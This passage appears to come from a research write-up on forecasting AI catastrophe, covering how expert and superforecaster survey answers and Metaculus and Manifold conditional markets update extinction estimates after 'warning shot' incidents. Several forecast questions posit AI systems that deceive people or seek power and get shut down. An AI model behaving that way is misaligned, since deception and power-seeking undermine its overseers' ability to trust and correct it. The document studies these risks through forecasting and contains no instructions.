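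A "no" is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that no such disaster happened or that a million people died and governments then acted effectively. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) avoids this by assuming the deaths, so forecasters predict only whether the policy response will be insufficient. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* has separate forecasts of extinction after a catastrophe with an insufficient response and after one with an adequate response, which comes closer to showing how much the response matters.

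### Smaller accidents, and a disaster that disappeared

JL50, titled "Warning shots", wasn't in the main survey. It requires AI to cause an event by 2040 that kills at least 200 people or does at least $2 billion of damage, and another such event at least two years later, by 2050. The interviewee had described misaligned systems whose deceptive behaviour was causing costly problems, while nobody had good ideas about what to do and politicians showed little interest. The written question doesn't require deception or misalignment, and it requires a second event instead of a lack of good ideas and political interest.

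People can check whether an AI accident has happened again, but a second accident is weak evidence that nobody responded to the first. Planes still crash in countries that take air safety very seriously. Two AI accidents in ten years could result from neglect, or from much wider use of systems that were becoming safer.

Several other interview questions about harm also missed the main survey:

| Question | What would have to happen |
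|---|---|
| HS40 | A company with a market value or revenue of at least $1 billion causes $10 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths that would not have happened without its AI. Harm of the same kind and scale happens again within five years |
| ZD40 | By 2040, AI accidents kill 1,000 people or do damage worth 0.001% of world output (about $1 billion if output is $100 trillion), and the harm in 2037–2040 is within 30% of its worst three-year level |
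| HN50 | By 2050, at least two of three kinds of serious cyberattack or security breach have happened, and someone has used AI to create a weapon able to kill 100,000 people |
| PV50 | Before 2050, an AI system causes 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage within a year, not purely through human error or malice. The researcher Chris Olah also thinks a full understanding of how the largest models work is out of reach for now |
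| HN70 | AI causes 10,000 deaths within a single year before 2070 |

HB30 also covers accidents, but its criteria are much broader. A nuclear malfunction or launch that an official blames on AI would count, and so would an official's statement that the country plans to include AI in its launch procedures.

The biggest change was to MD40. The interviewee had proposed a major AI disaster that leads the United States, China, Israel and other countries to coordinate closely on alignment, under a team experienced in existential risk. The written question is whether, by 2050, an international body with a budget of at least $20 million promotes and verifies standards for AI development. The United States and China must be members, and leaders of alignment organisations must agree that the people running it understand the risk of existential catastrophe.

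The criteria for MD40 no longer include a disaster. McCaslin and colleagues still list it among the questions that combine harm with a political response, although only its prompt does so. A forecast conditional on MD40 could show how reassuring such a body would be, but not whether a disaster that produced it would leave humanity safer overall.

### Why the response matters so much

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10%. After a serious AI incident, they would raise it to 25% if the response was poor and lower it to 5% if it was good. If they think the two responses are equally likely, their estimate after the incident, before the response is known, is 15%. If they think a good response is 80% likely, it is 9%, slightly lower than before. So two people can agree on what the risk would be after each response and still disagree about whether the incident is bad news, because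 one of them expects governments to respond better.

A question that specifies a poor response, as CX50 does, would elicit the 25% figure. CX30 leaves forecasters to guess the response, so their answers mix their views of the danger with their views of politics. Also asking how likely a good response is would help separate the two.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked why the experts thought extinction more likely after a warning shot, when the alarm might lead people to take the danger seriously. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those who did might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful reaction. It also pointed to the concerned group in the 2023 debate, which overlapped with these experts. That group would have lowered its estimate after escalating warning shots, but only in the in-depth version of that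 question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which some participants thought warning events would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The survey also asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

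Because of the ceiling on conditional forecasts, such an event could multiply a forecaster's risk estimate by at most about 1.6 if they had given the event a 62% chance, and by at most about 1.4 if they had given it a 70% chance. Low thresholds therefore make the absence of an incident more informative. A forecaster who is nearly sure that some laboratory will report a deceptive AI by 2030 will learn very little from such a report, but may have a lot to rethink if none appears.

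## How far the incident questions moved forecasters

In July 2023, McCaslin and colleagues put the 13 selected questions to eight superforecasters and 11 experts. The superforecasters had just taken part in the 2023 debate as skeptics, and their mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.25%. The experts came from the organisers' list of candidates for that debate, and their mean estimate was 16.8%. For each question, respondents estimated the chance of the event, then the chance of extinction if the event happened. The researchers paid them a fixed sum for finishing.

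The superforecasters worked through the whole list. The experts had less time, so each of them saw three or six questions picked at random, and only four to six experts rated each question. Seven of the superforecasters also rated CX50 and HB30 in the follow-up survey.

Every superforecaster in the sample was skeptical and nearly every expert was worried, so if the groups rate a question differently, the survey can't show whether the cause is their starting estimates, their training or their forecasting skill. Past accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between them either, since the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

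### Large averages, small typical updates

The table gives each group's mean answers to the incident questions, with two capability questions at the bottom for comparison. Relative risk is the mean of each person's own factor.

| Question | Superforecasters: chance | Relative risk | POM | Experts: chance | Relative risk | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (CX30, 2030) | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
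| Deceptive AI (ZD30, 2030) | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| AI in nuclear weapons systems (HB30, 2030) | 18% | 1.5 | 0.68% | not asked | | |
| Shutdown after power-seeking (ZA50, 2050) | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| A million deaths and an ineffectual response (CX50, 2050) | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | not asked | | |
| *AI buys goods on its own (EX30, 2030)* | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98% |
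| *AI matches graduate students in an exam (2040)* | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% | 60% | 1.4 | 4.19% |

These figures suggest that the superforecasters would change their forecasts a lot in response to harm from AI, but very little in response to new abilities. They thought it more likely than not that an AI would match graduate students in an exam by 2040, but on average its doing so would not change their estimate of extinction risk.

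The averages for the incident questions are misleading. Across all the questions that came from the interviews, the superforecasters' mean relative risk was 3.6 for events by 2030 and 4.6 for later ones, but the middle half of their answers lay between 1 and 1.5 for both. A forecaster who starts at 0.25% and multiplies by 1.5 ends up below 0.4%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1 to 1.2 for the 2030 questions and from 1 to 2 for the later ones. So in both groups, the usual response to one of these events was a small rise or no change. Every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it.

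These figures are means, whereas those from the 2023 debate were mostly medians. One extreme answer among eight affects a mean much more than a median, so differences between the two studies' numbers for similar events, such as the shutdown of a power-seeking system, are partly due to the averaging method.

### The answer that put CX30 first

CX30 had the highest mean POM of any 2030 question in both groups. Among the superforecasters, one person is responsible for that.

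This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would go from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a hundredfold increase. The rest follows from the formulas in the first section. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate falls to

(0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5% ≈ 0.05%

which is half of where it started. The POM comes to 25%, the figure that McCaslin and colleagues report. When VOI is calculated from the divergences, over nine-tenths of it comes from the "yes" answer, which this person expects one time in 200. The other 199 times, the news would be that nothing happened, and an estimate of one in a thousand would become one in two thousand.

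The answer is coherent. A 0.5% chance multiplied by a 10% risk is 0.05%, so this forecaster places half of the century's extinction risk in worlds where AI has shut large numbers of people out of some part of ordinary life by 2030.

The other seven superforecasters answered quite differently. They gave CX30 an average chance of 18%, and their average relative risk was about 1. Three of them wouldn't change their estimates, one would become less worried, and the remaining three would worry more. Taking the one person out of the averages leaves this:

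| CX30, superforecasters | All eight | Without the extreme answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chance of the event | 16% | 18% |
| Mean relative risk | 13.4 | about 1 |
| Mean POM | 3.55% | about 0.5% |

If CX30's POM were 0.5%, it would drop from first to about fifth among the eight questions resolving by 2030, provided the others' scores stayed roughly the same.

The eight people may not have been picturing the same event. Someone thinking of CX30's loosest criterion would find the event fairly likely and not very informative, while someone who went by the title might imagine something much less likely and much worse. A forecaster who starts at 0.1% and gives the event the others' average chance of 18% can't coherently go above about 0.56% if it happens, so only someone who thought the event very unlikely could coherently make a hundredfold update.

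McCaslin and colleagues say that CX50 also benefits from a single strong opinion. Its mean relative risk of 23.2 and POM of 6.34% are the highest superforecaster figures in the survey. To test how fragile such results were, they redrew the respondents at random many times and counted how often each question beat the others with similar deadlines. CX50 won 67% of its comparisons. If the redraws allowed repeats, as is usual, a redraw of seven people from seven will include any given person 66% of the time, so CX50 seems to have won when the person with the strong opinion was in the sample and lost otherwise. CX30 won 83%, which suggests that it ranked around the middle in the redraws without its outlier.

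The most robust incident question for superforecasters was ZA50, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI. Its POM of 1.59% was lower than the other two, but it won 87% of its comparisons in the redraws, the most of any question. To adjust for people who give high or low scores to everything, the researchers also measured how far each score was above or below that person's own average. ZA50 was about half a standard deviation above average, while CX30 and CX50 were barely above it.

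This bears on one of the study's main conclusions, that superforecasters tend to learn most from concrete harms while experts put more weight on capabilities and on whether anyone has solved alignment. The superforecasters' top two questions were about concrete harm, but each ranked that high because of one respondent. ZA50 doesn't require any harm, and neither does CQ30, the 2030 question that superforecasters most agreed was informative. CQ30 resolves "yes" if enough virologists and synthetic biologists think that a pathogen able to threaten humanity with extinction will probably be possible within 70 years, and that making one could cost under $5 million. Its criteria don't mention AI. No superforecaster gave it a POM above 5.2%, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that such questions do well because they leave out the unlikely or divisive step of somebody using the technology. The 2023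 debate is better evidence for the conclusion about concrete harm, because the skeptics' preferences showed up in medians there.

### What the experts would learn

Five experts rated CX30, and one of them was also an outlier, with a 5% chance and a threefold update. The other four still average a 45% chance and a relative risk of about 1.6, which is a large update because a 45% chance caps the factor at 2.2. CX30's first place is therefore more believable for the experts than for the superforecasters, even though fewer experts rated it. The average factor of 1.9 across all five would raise the group's mean estimate from 17% to about 32%.

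ZD30, the deceptive AI question, would move them little if it happened. They mostly expected it already, giving it a 66% chance, and it would raise their estimates by only about a tenth on average. If there were no such finding by 2030, an expert who held exactly those average views would lower their estimate by about a fifth.

The answers about power-seeking follow the same pattern. If developers shut down such a system by 2050, the experts' estimates would rise by a factor of 1.4 on average, from 17% to about 24%. If no such shutdown occurs, they would fall to 0.6 times their original level, or about 10%. In McCaslin and colleagues' diagram of the experts' updates on three of their highest-rated questions, no shutdown was the most reassuring outcome. That makes sense because ZA50 requires so little to resolve "yes". If even that hadn't happened by 2050, AI would probably have turned out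 much weaker or much better behaved than these experts expected.

They expected to learn far more from the questions with later deadlines. Their mean POM was 5.9% for questions resolving after 2030 and 0.63% for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043). The difference is only just statistically significant, but it held when any single question or respondent was removed. The superforecasters showed no such pattern, with means of 1.5% for the later questions and 1.2% for the earlier ones. Without CX50, their mean for the later questions would have been about 0.6%.

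Incidents account for little of the experts' difference. The questions that scored highest with experts were CX70 (no aligned AGI by 2070), at 14.71%, and VL70 (high AI spending while alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention), at 10.19%. ZA50 scored 3%, less than the exam question. A later deadline gives the matter more time to be settled, and people who expect powerful AI within a few decades would expect to know a good deal about their fate by 2070. This fits Rosenberg and colleagues' explanation for the small updates in the 2023 debate, where most of the cruxes had to resolve within seven years.

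The groups sometimes disagreed about whether an event should raise or lower their estimates. The absence of aligned AGI in 2070 would raise the experts' estimates by half on average and lower the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have taken this as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind. The pathogen question had the opposite effect, multiplying the superforecasters' estimates by 1.9 on average and the experts' by 0.8, though only five experts answered it.

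### Four events in combination

In a further survey of the superforecasters between February and May 2024, McCaslin and colleagues asked how several events together would change a forecast, which the 2023 organisers had not done. They chose four questions that had scored well: CX30, the pathogen question (CQ30), CX50 and ZA50. Each can turn out "yes" or "no", which makes sixteen possible combinations.

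Seven superforecasters used a spreadsheet to estimate the probability of each of the sixteen combinations, with the total forced to equal 100%, and the probability of extinction if that combination occurred. The spreadsheet calculated the overall extinction risk implied by each person's answers and showed it to them. The researchers then averaged the probabilities of the combinations and the conditional estimates separately to build one tree for the group, which gave an overall extinction risk of 0.94%.

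| What happens | Relative risk | Estimate of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All four events | 10.7 | about 10% |
| Pathogens become feasible and AI kills a million people | 6.6 | 6.21% |
| Neither of those two | about 0.5 | about 0.5% |
| None of the four | 0.3 | about 0.3% |

The second and third rows cover every outcome of the remaining two questions.

Multiplying the four relative risks from the earlier surveys would give a factor of more than 1,400, which would raise a starting estimate of 0.25% above 100%. When the superforecasters considered the events together, they arrived at a factor of 10.7. The gap is partly due to the extreme answers that inflated the separate averages, and partly to the higher starting estimate, which leaves less room for large factors. The events also overlap as evidence. If AI had killed a million people by accident, it would be surprising if developers had never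 had to shut down a system that was seeking power, so news of the shutdown would add little evidence.

The group gave a 2.82% chance to the combination of feasible pathogens and a million deaths, and a 6.21% risk of extinction in that case. The product is about 0.18 percentage points of the tree's total extinction risk of 0.94%. The remaining risk, roughly four-fifths of the total, comes from futures where at least one of these two warnings does not come by its deadline.

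#### Why the starting estimate had risen

The same superforecasters had averaged 0.25% in July 2023. By the time of the scenario survey, one had raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say the two may have reacted to events in the months between, or to thinking through the scenarios.

If the exercise caused the rise, the earlier answers are less trustworthy, because it would show that more detailed questions can quadruple a forecaster's estimate without any news. This explanation would also match the skeptic in the 2023 debate who multiplied an estimate by ten after considering what might happen before 2030. The survey results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because nobody recorded estimates immediately before the exercise.

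Those two revisions explain only part of the rise. Averaged over seven people, they add 0.5 percentage points to the mean, which would bring it to 0.8% at most. The rest probably comes from how the researchers built the tree. They averaged the probabilities and the conditional estimates separately, which combines one person's alarming estimate for a scenario with other people's higher probabilities for it, so the result need not equal the average of the seven people's own totals.

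The forecaster at 4.2% also accounts for at least three-quarters of the sum of the seven individual estimates. The tree's absolute percentages mostly reflect this one person, who was by then not especially skeptical, even though the tree is labelled as the skeptical superforecasters' view.

### Would the same people give the same answers again?

About two months before the main survey, the superforecasters rated most of the same questions, spending roughly a minute on each. If the ratings measure a settled opinion, the two sets of scores should agree. The table shows the group's mean POM for each question both times, and the share of comparisons the question won in the redraws.

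| Question | Quick rating | Slow rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| CX30 (locked out) | 0.26% | 3.55% | 83% |
| ZD30 (deceptive AI) | 1.32% | 0.98% | 64% |
| HB30 (nuclear weapons) | 1.66% | 0.68% | 50% |
| CQ30 (pathogens) | 7.84% | 1.37% | 75% |
| VL30 (AI revenue) | 0% | 1.68% | 59% |
| ZA50 (power-seeking) | 1.71% | 1.59% | 87% |
| CX50 (a million deaths) | 6.82% | 6.34% | 67% |

The correlation for the 2030 questions was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.31. Two people were consistent, with correlations above 0.8, and five had correlations close to zero or slightly negative. The eighth person's quick ratings were missing. Opinions could change greatly, as with the AI revenue question, which scored exactly zero on every respondent's answers in the quick round but came second in the slow round.

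The correlation of 0.99 for the later questions is mostly a statistical artefact. One person gave CX50 a score far above everything else in both rounds, and a single pair like that can produce a near-perfect correlation even if all the other pairs are random. Among the later questions apart from CX50 and ZA50, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4, which is still better than for the 2030 questions.

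For the 2030 questions, forecasters' answers after one minute correlated weakly with their answers after 20 minutes. The correlation was 0.37 for the chance of the event and 0.2 for the chance of extinction if it happened. The median chance of an event also rose with the extra time, from 12% to 23% for the 2030 questions and from 10% to 25% for the later ones. It's hard to be confident that these estimates would have stayed the same after a day's thought.

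Changes in wording explain some of the inconsistency. The pathogen question, for instance, was only half written at the time of the quick round. But the wording of CX30 stayed the same, and its mean score still rose nearly fourteenfold.

ZA50 did fairly well, with almost the same average both times. But even for ZA50, several people's scores changed noticeably, and the changes happened to cancel out.

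### Whether to keep the extreme answers

McCaslin and colleagues knew that single respondents were producing their highest scores but kept those respondents' answers, mainly because the sample was small. In a group of eight, an apparent outlier may be the only representative of a real faction, and a larger survey might find many people with the same opinion. They also checked the extreme answer on CX30 for signs of a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, and concluded that it was genuine.

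This argument has some merit, because a median would have discarded the most interesting answer in the survey, and anyone looking for warning signs would want to know that a careful forecaster considers one event a hundredfold red flag. It is a weaker argument for ranking the questions by their means. A view that one superforecaster in 50 holds has about a 15% chance of turning up in a group of eight. The superforecasters rated 15 questions, and if each question had its own small minority who rated it very highly, at least one such person would almost certainly appear in the results. Their favoured question would then top the list, although another group of eight would have put a different one there.

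The quick ratings can help check for a faction, because a real opinion should last two months. The person who gave CX30 its high score had given the identically worded question a POM of only 1.8% in the quick round. In that round they gave the pathogen question 43%, which later fell to 1.2%. The change in the pathogen question's wording may explain its fall, but nothing comparable explains CX30's rise. The extreme opinion of CX50 appeared in both rounds. The argument for keeping outliers is therefore reasonable for CX50 but rather poor for CX30.

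No difference in mean POM between any two questions was statistically significant, in either group. The researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons because some differences will look significant by chance. Almost every corrected value was 1, the maximum. The lowest was 0.638, for the difference between the experts' highest and lowest scores among the later questions (14.71% and 0.25%). The survey had too few respondents to establish that any one incident is a better crux than another, though it could compare whole sets of questions, such as early ones with late ones, or these questions with the popular ones on forecasting platforms.

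### Incoherent first answers

Many first answers from superforecasters and experts exceeded the ceiling on conditional forecasts, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The survey software checked each answer and asked once for a revision if it was too high. If the new numbers still conflicted, the researchers followed up afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues list these difficulties among the study's limitations and admit that they find conditional forecasting hard too.

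A revision can make a forecaster's numbers consistent without making them more informative, because there is more than one way to fix them. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 0.1%, gives an incident a 20% chance, and says they would go to 1% if it happened. Those answers imply a risk of at least 0.2%, twice the original estimate. The forecaster could cut the chance of the incident to 5% and keep the 1% conditional estimate, which gives a POM of about 10.5%. They could also keep the 20% chance and cut the conditional estimate to 0.3%, which gives about 4.8%. Both fixes are coherent, but the second score is less than half the first, and the forecaster may have chosen between them only because one number was easier to change.

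### Stated updates and observed ones

All these scores rest on people's predictions of how they would react. Another method is to wait for a crux to resolve and measure how far opinion moves. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, did this with prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. They had eight language models each propose one crux per question for 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket, with every crux due to resolve within a 30-day window. They compared the average market price in the 24 hours before each crux resolved with the price in the 24 hours after.

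Cruxes from the best model moved the market by an average of 0.016 bits (divergence measured with base-2 logarithms), compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment. The largest movement in each window, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.129. So choosing informative cruxes is difficult even on ordinary political and economic questions with deadlines a few months away.

Dai and colleagues score each model's cruxes only as a set. They decline to give a VOI for any single crux because VOI depends on what would happen after a "yes" and after a "no", and only one of these occurs. Dai and colleagues say they have no principled way to work out the chance of the crux or the estimate on the branch that didn't occur. The conditional-trees ratings use forecasters' own guesses for these values, but for the 2030 questions those guesses had hardly any relation to the ones the same forecasters had made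 two months before.

Small differences in wording can also make a crux question resolve after people have already changed their minds. After the theft of jewels from the Louvre, one model's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market moved by 0.135 bits on the arrests but by only 0.002 bits on the charges four days later, because it had already reacted to the arrests. The delay is much longer for CX50. Most forecasters would surely revise their estimates on the day of the disaster, but the question can resolve only after a panel has judged the world's response over as much as two years.

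McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again after the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether estimates changed as predicted. By their own numbers, the forecaster whose answers drew attention to CX30 will probably see it resolve "no" and lower their estimate from 0.1% to 0.05%. Ordinary inconsistency in their answers could hide a change that small. A "no" also wouldn't show whether they would really have raised their estimate to 10% after a "yes".

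## Incident conditionals on Metaculus and Manifold

The conditional-trees survey had too few respondents to show that one incident was a better crux than another. Public platforms could attract more forecasters, because anyone can join and the questions stay open for years. In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute had some of its most informative questions posted on Metaculus and Manifold, which handle conditional questions differently.

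### How a conditional pair works

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains the format with an example about two technology companies.

1. A user picks two existing yes-or-no questions. The *parent* is whether the search engine Bing will have at least 5% of the market in March 2024. The *child* is whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, will be below $1 trillion by 2025. Moderators review the pair before it goes live.
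2. Forecasters give two probabilities for the child, one supposing that the parent resolves "yes" and one supposing "no". The community gave 56% and 44%.
3. Once the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the branch that didn't happen.
4. Once the child resolves, Metaculus scores the remaining forecast like any other.

If Bing did not reach 5% and Alphabet's value fell anyway, only the 44% forecast would count. Metaculus later allowed the child question to be numeric, but the parent must still be yes-or-no.

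Two forecasters can agree on the probabilities for the Bing and Alphabet questions but disagree about whether the two are related. A conditional pair reveals that disagreement. It also allows a simple check, because a consistent forecaster's overall estimate for the child question must lie between their estimates for the two branches.

Annulment gives forecasters less reason to work on a branch the less likely they think it is, though it doesn't reward dishonesty, since each forecast is scored only if its condition is met. Someone who gives an incident a 1% chance expects Metaculus to annul their "if yes" forecast 99 times out of 100. Forecasters therefore have the least reason to think hard about red flags, the unlikely events that would change an estimate most.

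Manifold's users trade with play money, and the price of an answer serves as its probability. A Metaculus forecaster considers both branches of a conditional together, but a Manifold trader can bet on only one. For the price to be a conditional probability, the market has to cancel trades and return the stakes when the condition fails. Otherwise a "yes" share would pay only if the incident and the extinction both happened. If the incident had a 34% chance, and extinction had a 34% chance given the incident, the share would be worth about 12% of its full payout instead of 34%.

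### Interview questions against popular ones

McCaslin and colleagues also checked whether the platforms already had good crux questions. They collected 265 questions about AI that would resolve in 2027 or later, 253 of them from Metaculus and Manifold. They compared the superforecasters' ratings of ten of the most popular questions with the ratings of 13 questions from the interviews.

McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative each question was by percent of maximum (POM). Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. The best platform question, about success in aligning superhuman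 AI, scored 0.28%. Questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored zero.

The ninefold figure is based on answers from eight superforecasters for most of the interview questions and seven for most of the platform questions. One of them gave the extreme answer on CX30, the question about AI locking many people out of some part of ordinary life. Without that answer, CX30 would score 0.5% and the ratio would be about six. Leaving out CX50, the question about a disaster with a million deaths, would cut the later ratio from eleven to about four.

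All the raters were also skeptics. The concerned experts rated only two of the platform questions. One of these, about AI matching graduate students in an exam, scored higher with them than the question about the shutdown of a power-seeking system.

The same superforecasters had helped filter the interview questions for informativeness, while McCaslin and colleagues chose the platform questions by popularity. This favours the interview questions, so part of the ninefold difference may come from the filtering rather than the interviews.

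The platforms were never designed to elicit informative questions. People forecast an election because they care who wins. Of Metaculus' five most popular questions in July 2024, McCaslin and colleagues found that only the one about an AI winning Olympiad gold seemed interesting mainly as a sign of something more important. They say a deliberate search for informative questions should be expected to find better ones than the platforms have. Since none of the ten platform questions was about an incident, the comparison can't show that users write poor incident questions.

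Metaculus and Manifold users seem to write few incident conditionals. McCaslin and colleagues tagged every question by topic, and harms from AI made up 20% of the tags on the interview questions, compared with 7% on the platform questions. Because a question could have several tags, this means about a third of the interview questions and a tenth of the platform questions concerned harms from AI. Only two platform questions dealt with AI systems seeking power or deceiving people. Part of the gap must come from the interviewees, most of whom were already worried about AI.

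### The August 2024 series

The Metaculus series that McCaslin and colleagues launched on 12 August 2024 contains the ultimate question, four indicators and four conditional pairs. Each pair has an indicator as its parent and the ultimate question as its child. The indicators are CX30, ZA50 (the shutdown of a power-seeking AI), CX50 and VL30 (whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years between 2023 and 2030).

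McCaslin and colleagues suspected that such technical questions would be less fun to forecast, but called posting them an inexpensive experiment. The user lbiii (2024) posted the ultimate question there as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, and by October 2025 it had 76 forecasters and a community forecast of 2%. An older, simpler Metaculus question about whether AI would be to blame for a global catastrophe had 433 forecasters.

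The community forecast does not show how much forecasters disagreed. In January 2025, when the ultimate question had 44 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. If half the forecasters were at 1% or below, the other half must have averaged at least 37%.

Even fewer people participated in the indicators. CX30 had 16 forecasters on Metaculus in January 2025 and five traders on Manifold. ZA50 had 12 forecasters on Metaculus in October 2024 and eight traders on Manifold. VL30 had 29 forecasters on Metaculus in September 2025, when the forecast had just moved 20 percentage points in a week, and three traders on Manifold.

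| Chance of the event | Metaculus | Manifold | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people locked out (CX30) | 7.9% | 34% | 16% | 37% |
| Power-seeking AI shut down (ZA50) | 70% | 66% | 38% | 54% |
| AI revenue keeps doubling (VL30) | 40% | 25% | 33% | 17% |

These forecasts limit what the Metaculus pairs could show. Because of the ceiling on conditional forecasts, a consistent forecaster who gives ZA50 a 70% chance could raise their estimate by a factor of at most 1.4 if it happened. The superforecasters' average factor was 2.4, which was possible only because they thought ZA50 less likely. For CX30, a forecast of 7.9% gives a limit of about 12.7, but the middle half of the Metaculus forecasts ran from 3% to 23%, with limits of 33 and 4.3 at those two values.

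#### The prices on each branch

Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* market covers all the branches with eight answers, which settle according to the outcomes of separate indicator markets. Its prices for three of the events appear below. The implied overall risk is the average of the "if yes" and "if no" prices, weighted by Manifold's price for the event. The relative risk is the "if yes" price divided by that average.

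| Event | Extinction risk if yes | Extinction risk if no | Implied overall risk | Relative risk | Superforecasters' mean relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CX30 | 34% | 8% | 17% | 2.0 | 13.4 |
| ZA50 | 45% | 13% | 34% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| VL30 | 13% | 5% | 7% | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The three implied risks are all estimates of the chance that AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people by 2100, so they should be equal, but they range from 7% to 34%.

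Thin trading in the indicator markets isn't the only cause. The branches for VL30 imply an overall risk between 5% and 13%, whatever the chance of VL30, while the branches for ZA50 imply a risk between 13% and 45%. The ranges meet only at 13%, and to accept both consistently, a trader would have to be certain that AI revenue will keep doubling and that no developer will shut down a power-seeking system before 2050.

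Only two people had traded in this market, for a total of 230 units of play money. The relative risks are lower than the superforecasters' averages, but this is no reason to think Manifold's users disagree with the superforecasters, because CX30's 13.4 came mostly from one superforecaster and Manifold's 2.0 came from at most two traders.

The remaining two prices assume an AI catastrophe before 2050, and they put extinction at 66% if the response was insufficient and 4% if it wasn't. On Metaculus, 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that the response to a million deaths would be insufficient, and by October 2025, 34 forecasters gave 80%. Combining that 80% with Manifold's prices gives an extinction risk of about 54% after the disaster but before the response is known. Manifold has no branch for a world without a catastrophe, so its prices don't show how much the catastrophe itself would raise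 the extinction estimate. Measured against the three implied risks above, an insufficient response would multiply that estimate by between two and nine. The superforecasters' average multiplier was 23.2, but they started below 1%, so their estimates had far more room to rise.

### Other questions about AI disasters

Metaculus had conditional questions long before it had conditional pairs. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes one on whether an AI catastrophe, if it occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The forecast from 241 people was 45%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 13% to 86%. The question can't give a relative risk because it covers only the branch in which a catastrophe occurs. The wide range shows that forecasters agree little about the severity of an AI catastrophe, even when they all assume that one occurs.

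The 45% forecast can also be combined with forecasts on related questions. Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100, and a 27% chance that AI would be responsible for such a catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives about a 4% chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity. Forecasters on another question gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population dropped below 400 million. If that applies to AI disasters too, the risk of extinction from AI is just under 1%.

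The direct forecasts were 2% for AI reducing humanity below 5,000 and 1% for extinction from any cause, which jzima (2017) asked about. These could be consistent, since a few thousand survivors might last until 2100. Rounding could also account for much of the gap. At probabilities this low, a conditional pair showing 2% on one branch and 1% on the other might reflect almost no difference or a fivefold one.

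Two further Metaculus questions concern incidents much closer to a warning shot. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an 80% chance that an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25% chance for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. That leaves 55% for a disaster that reaches only the lower threshold. The questions count only disasters in which the AI system behaves unexpectedly. They exclude disasters that somebody ordered the AI to cause and those caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system.

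With a probability of 80%, the smaller malfunction would make a weak parent for a question about extinction, because it could raise an estimate by a quarter at most. The absence of a malfunction could change the estimate more. A forecaster who puts extinction at 2% and would raise that to 2.3% after a malfunction must lower it to 0.8% without one. But the negligence rule makes a "no" harder to interpret. If a company stopped watching its AI system and the system killed 200 people, the question could still resolve "no", so the "no" branch would include some worlds with deadly AI accidents.

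The creator of one Manifold market asked whether more than a year would pass between the hundredth death caused by an "agentic" AI and the billionth. One commenter wondered whether a hundred deaths from the errors of AI medical assistants, spread over several years, would start the one-year period. The same commenter pointed out that very few people expect Manifold to survive a disaster that kills a billion people.

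### Nobody collects on extinction

A forecaster who correctly predicts extinction will never receive the points. Metaculus can score a forecast on the ultimate question only if people survive to run the site, and in nearly all such worlds the right answer was "no". The best strategy for collecting points is therefore to enter the lowest probability the site allows on both branches. Someone who believes 10% if an incident happens and 1% if it doesn't would score better in every surviving world by entering 0.1% for both. This would erase the tenfold difference between the branches, which the pair was meant to measure.

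The reward is also very far off. In a 2021 discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the commenter MichaelA thought it a bit strong to call it "virtually certain" that by 2100 a forecaster will be dead, Metaculus will have closed, or the forecaster will no longer care about its points. Another commenter, Pablo, replied with estimates of a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists, a 1% chance that the user is alive, and perhaps a 15% chance that the user still cares. Together these give less than one chance in ten thousand.

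If the points are worth nothing, forecasters have less incentive to be accurate, but they also have little to gain by shading a forecast towards zero. The mean of 19.1% in January 2025 suggests that many weren't doing so, since a high forecast loses points in every outcome where Metaculus can award them. These forecasters may have been honest, careless or making a statement, and the scoring doesn't show which.

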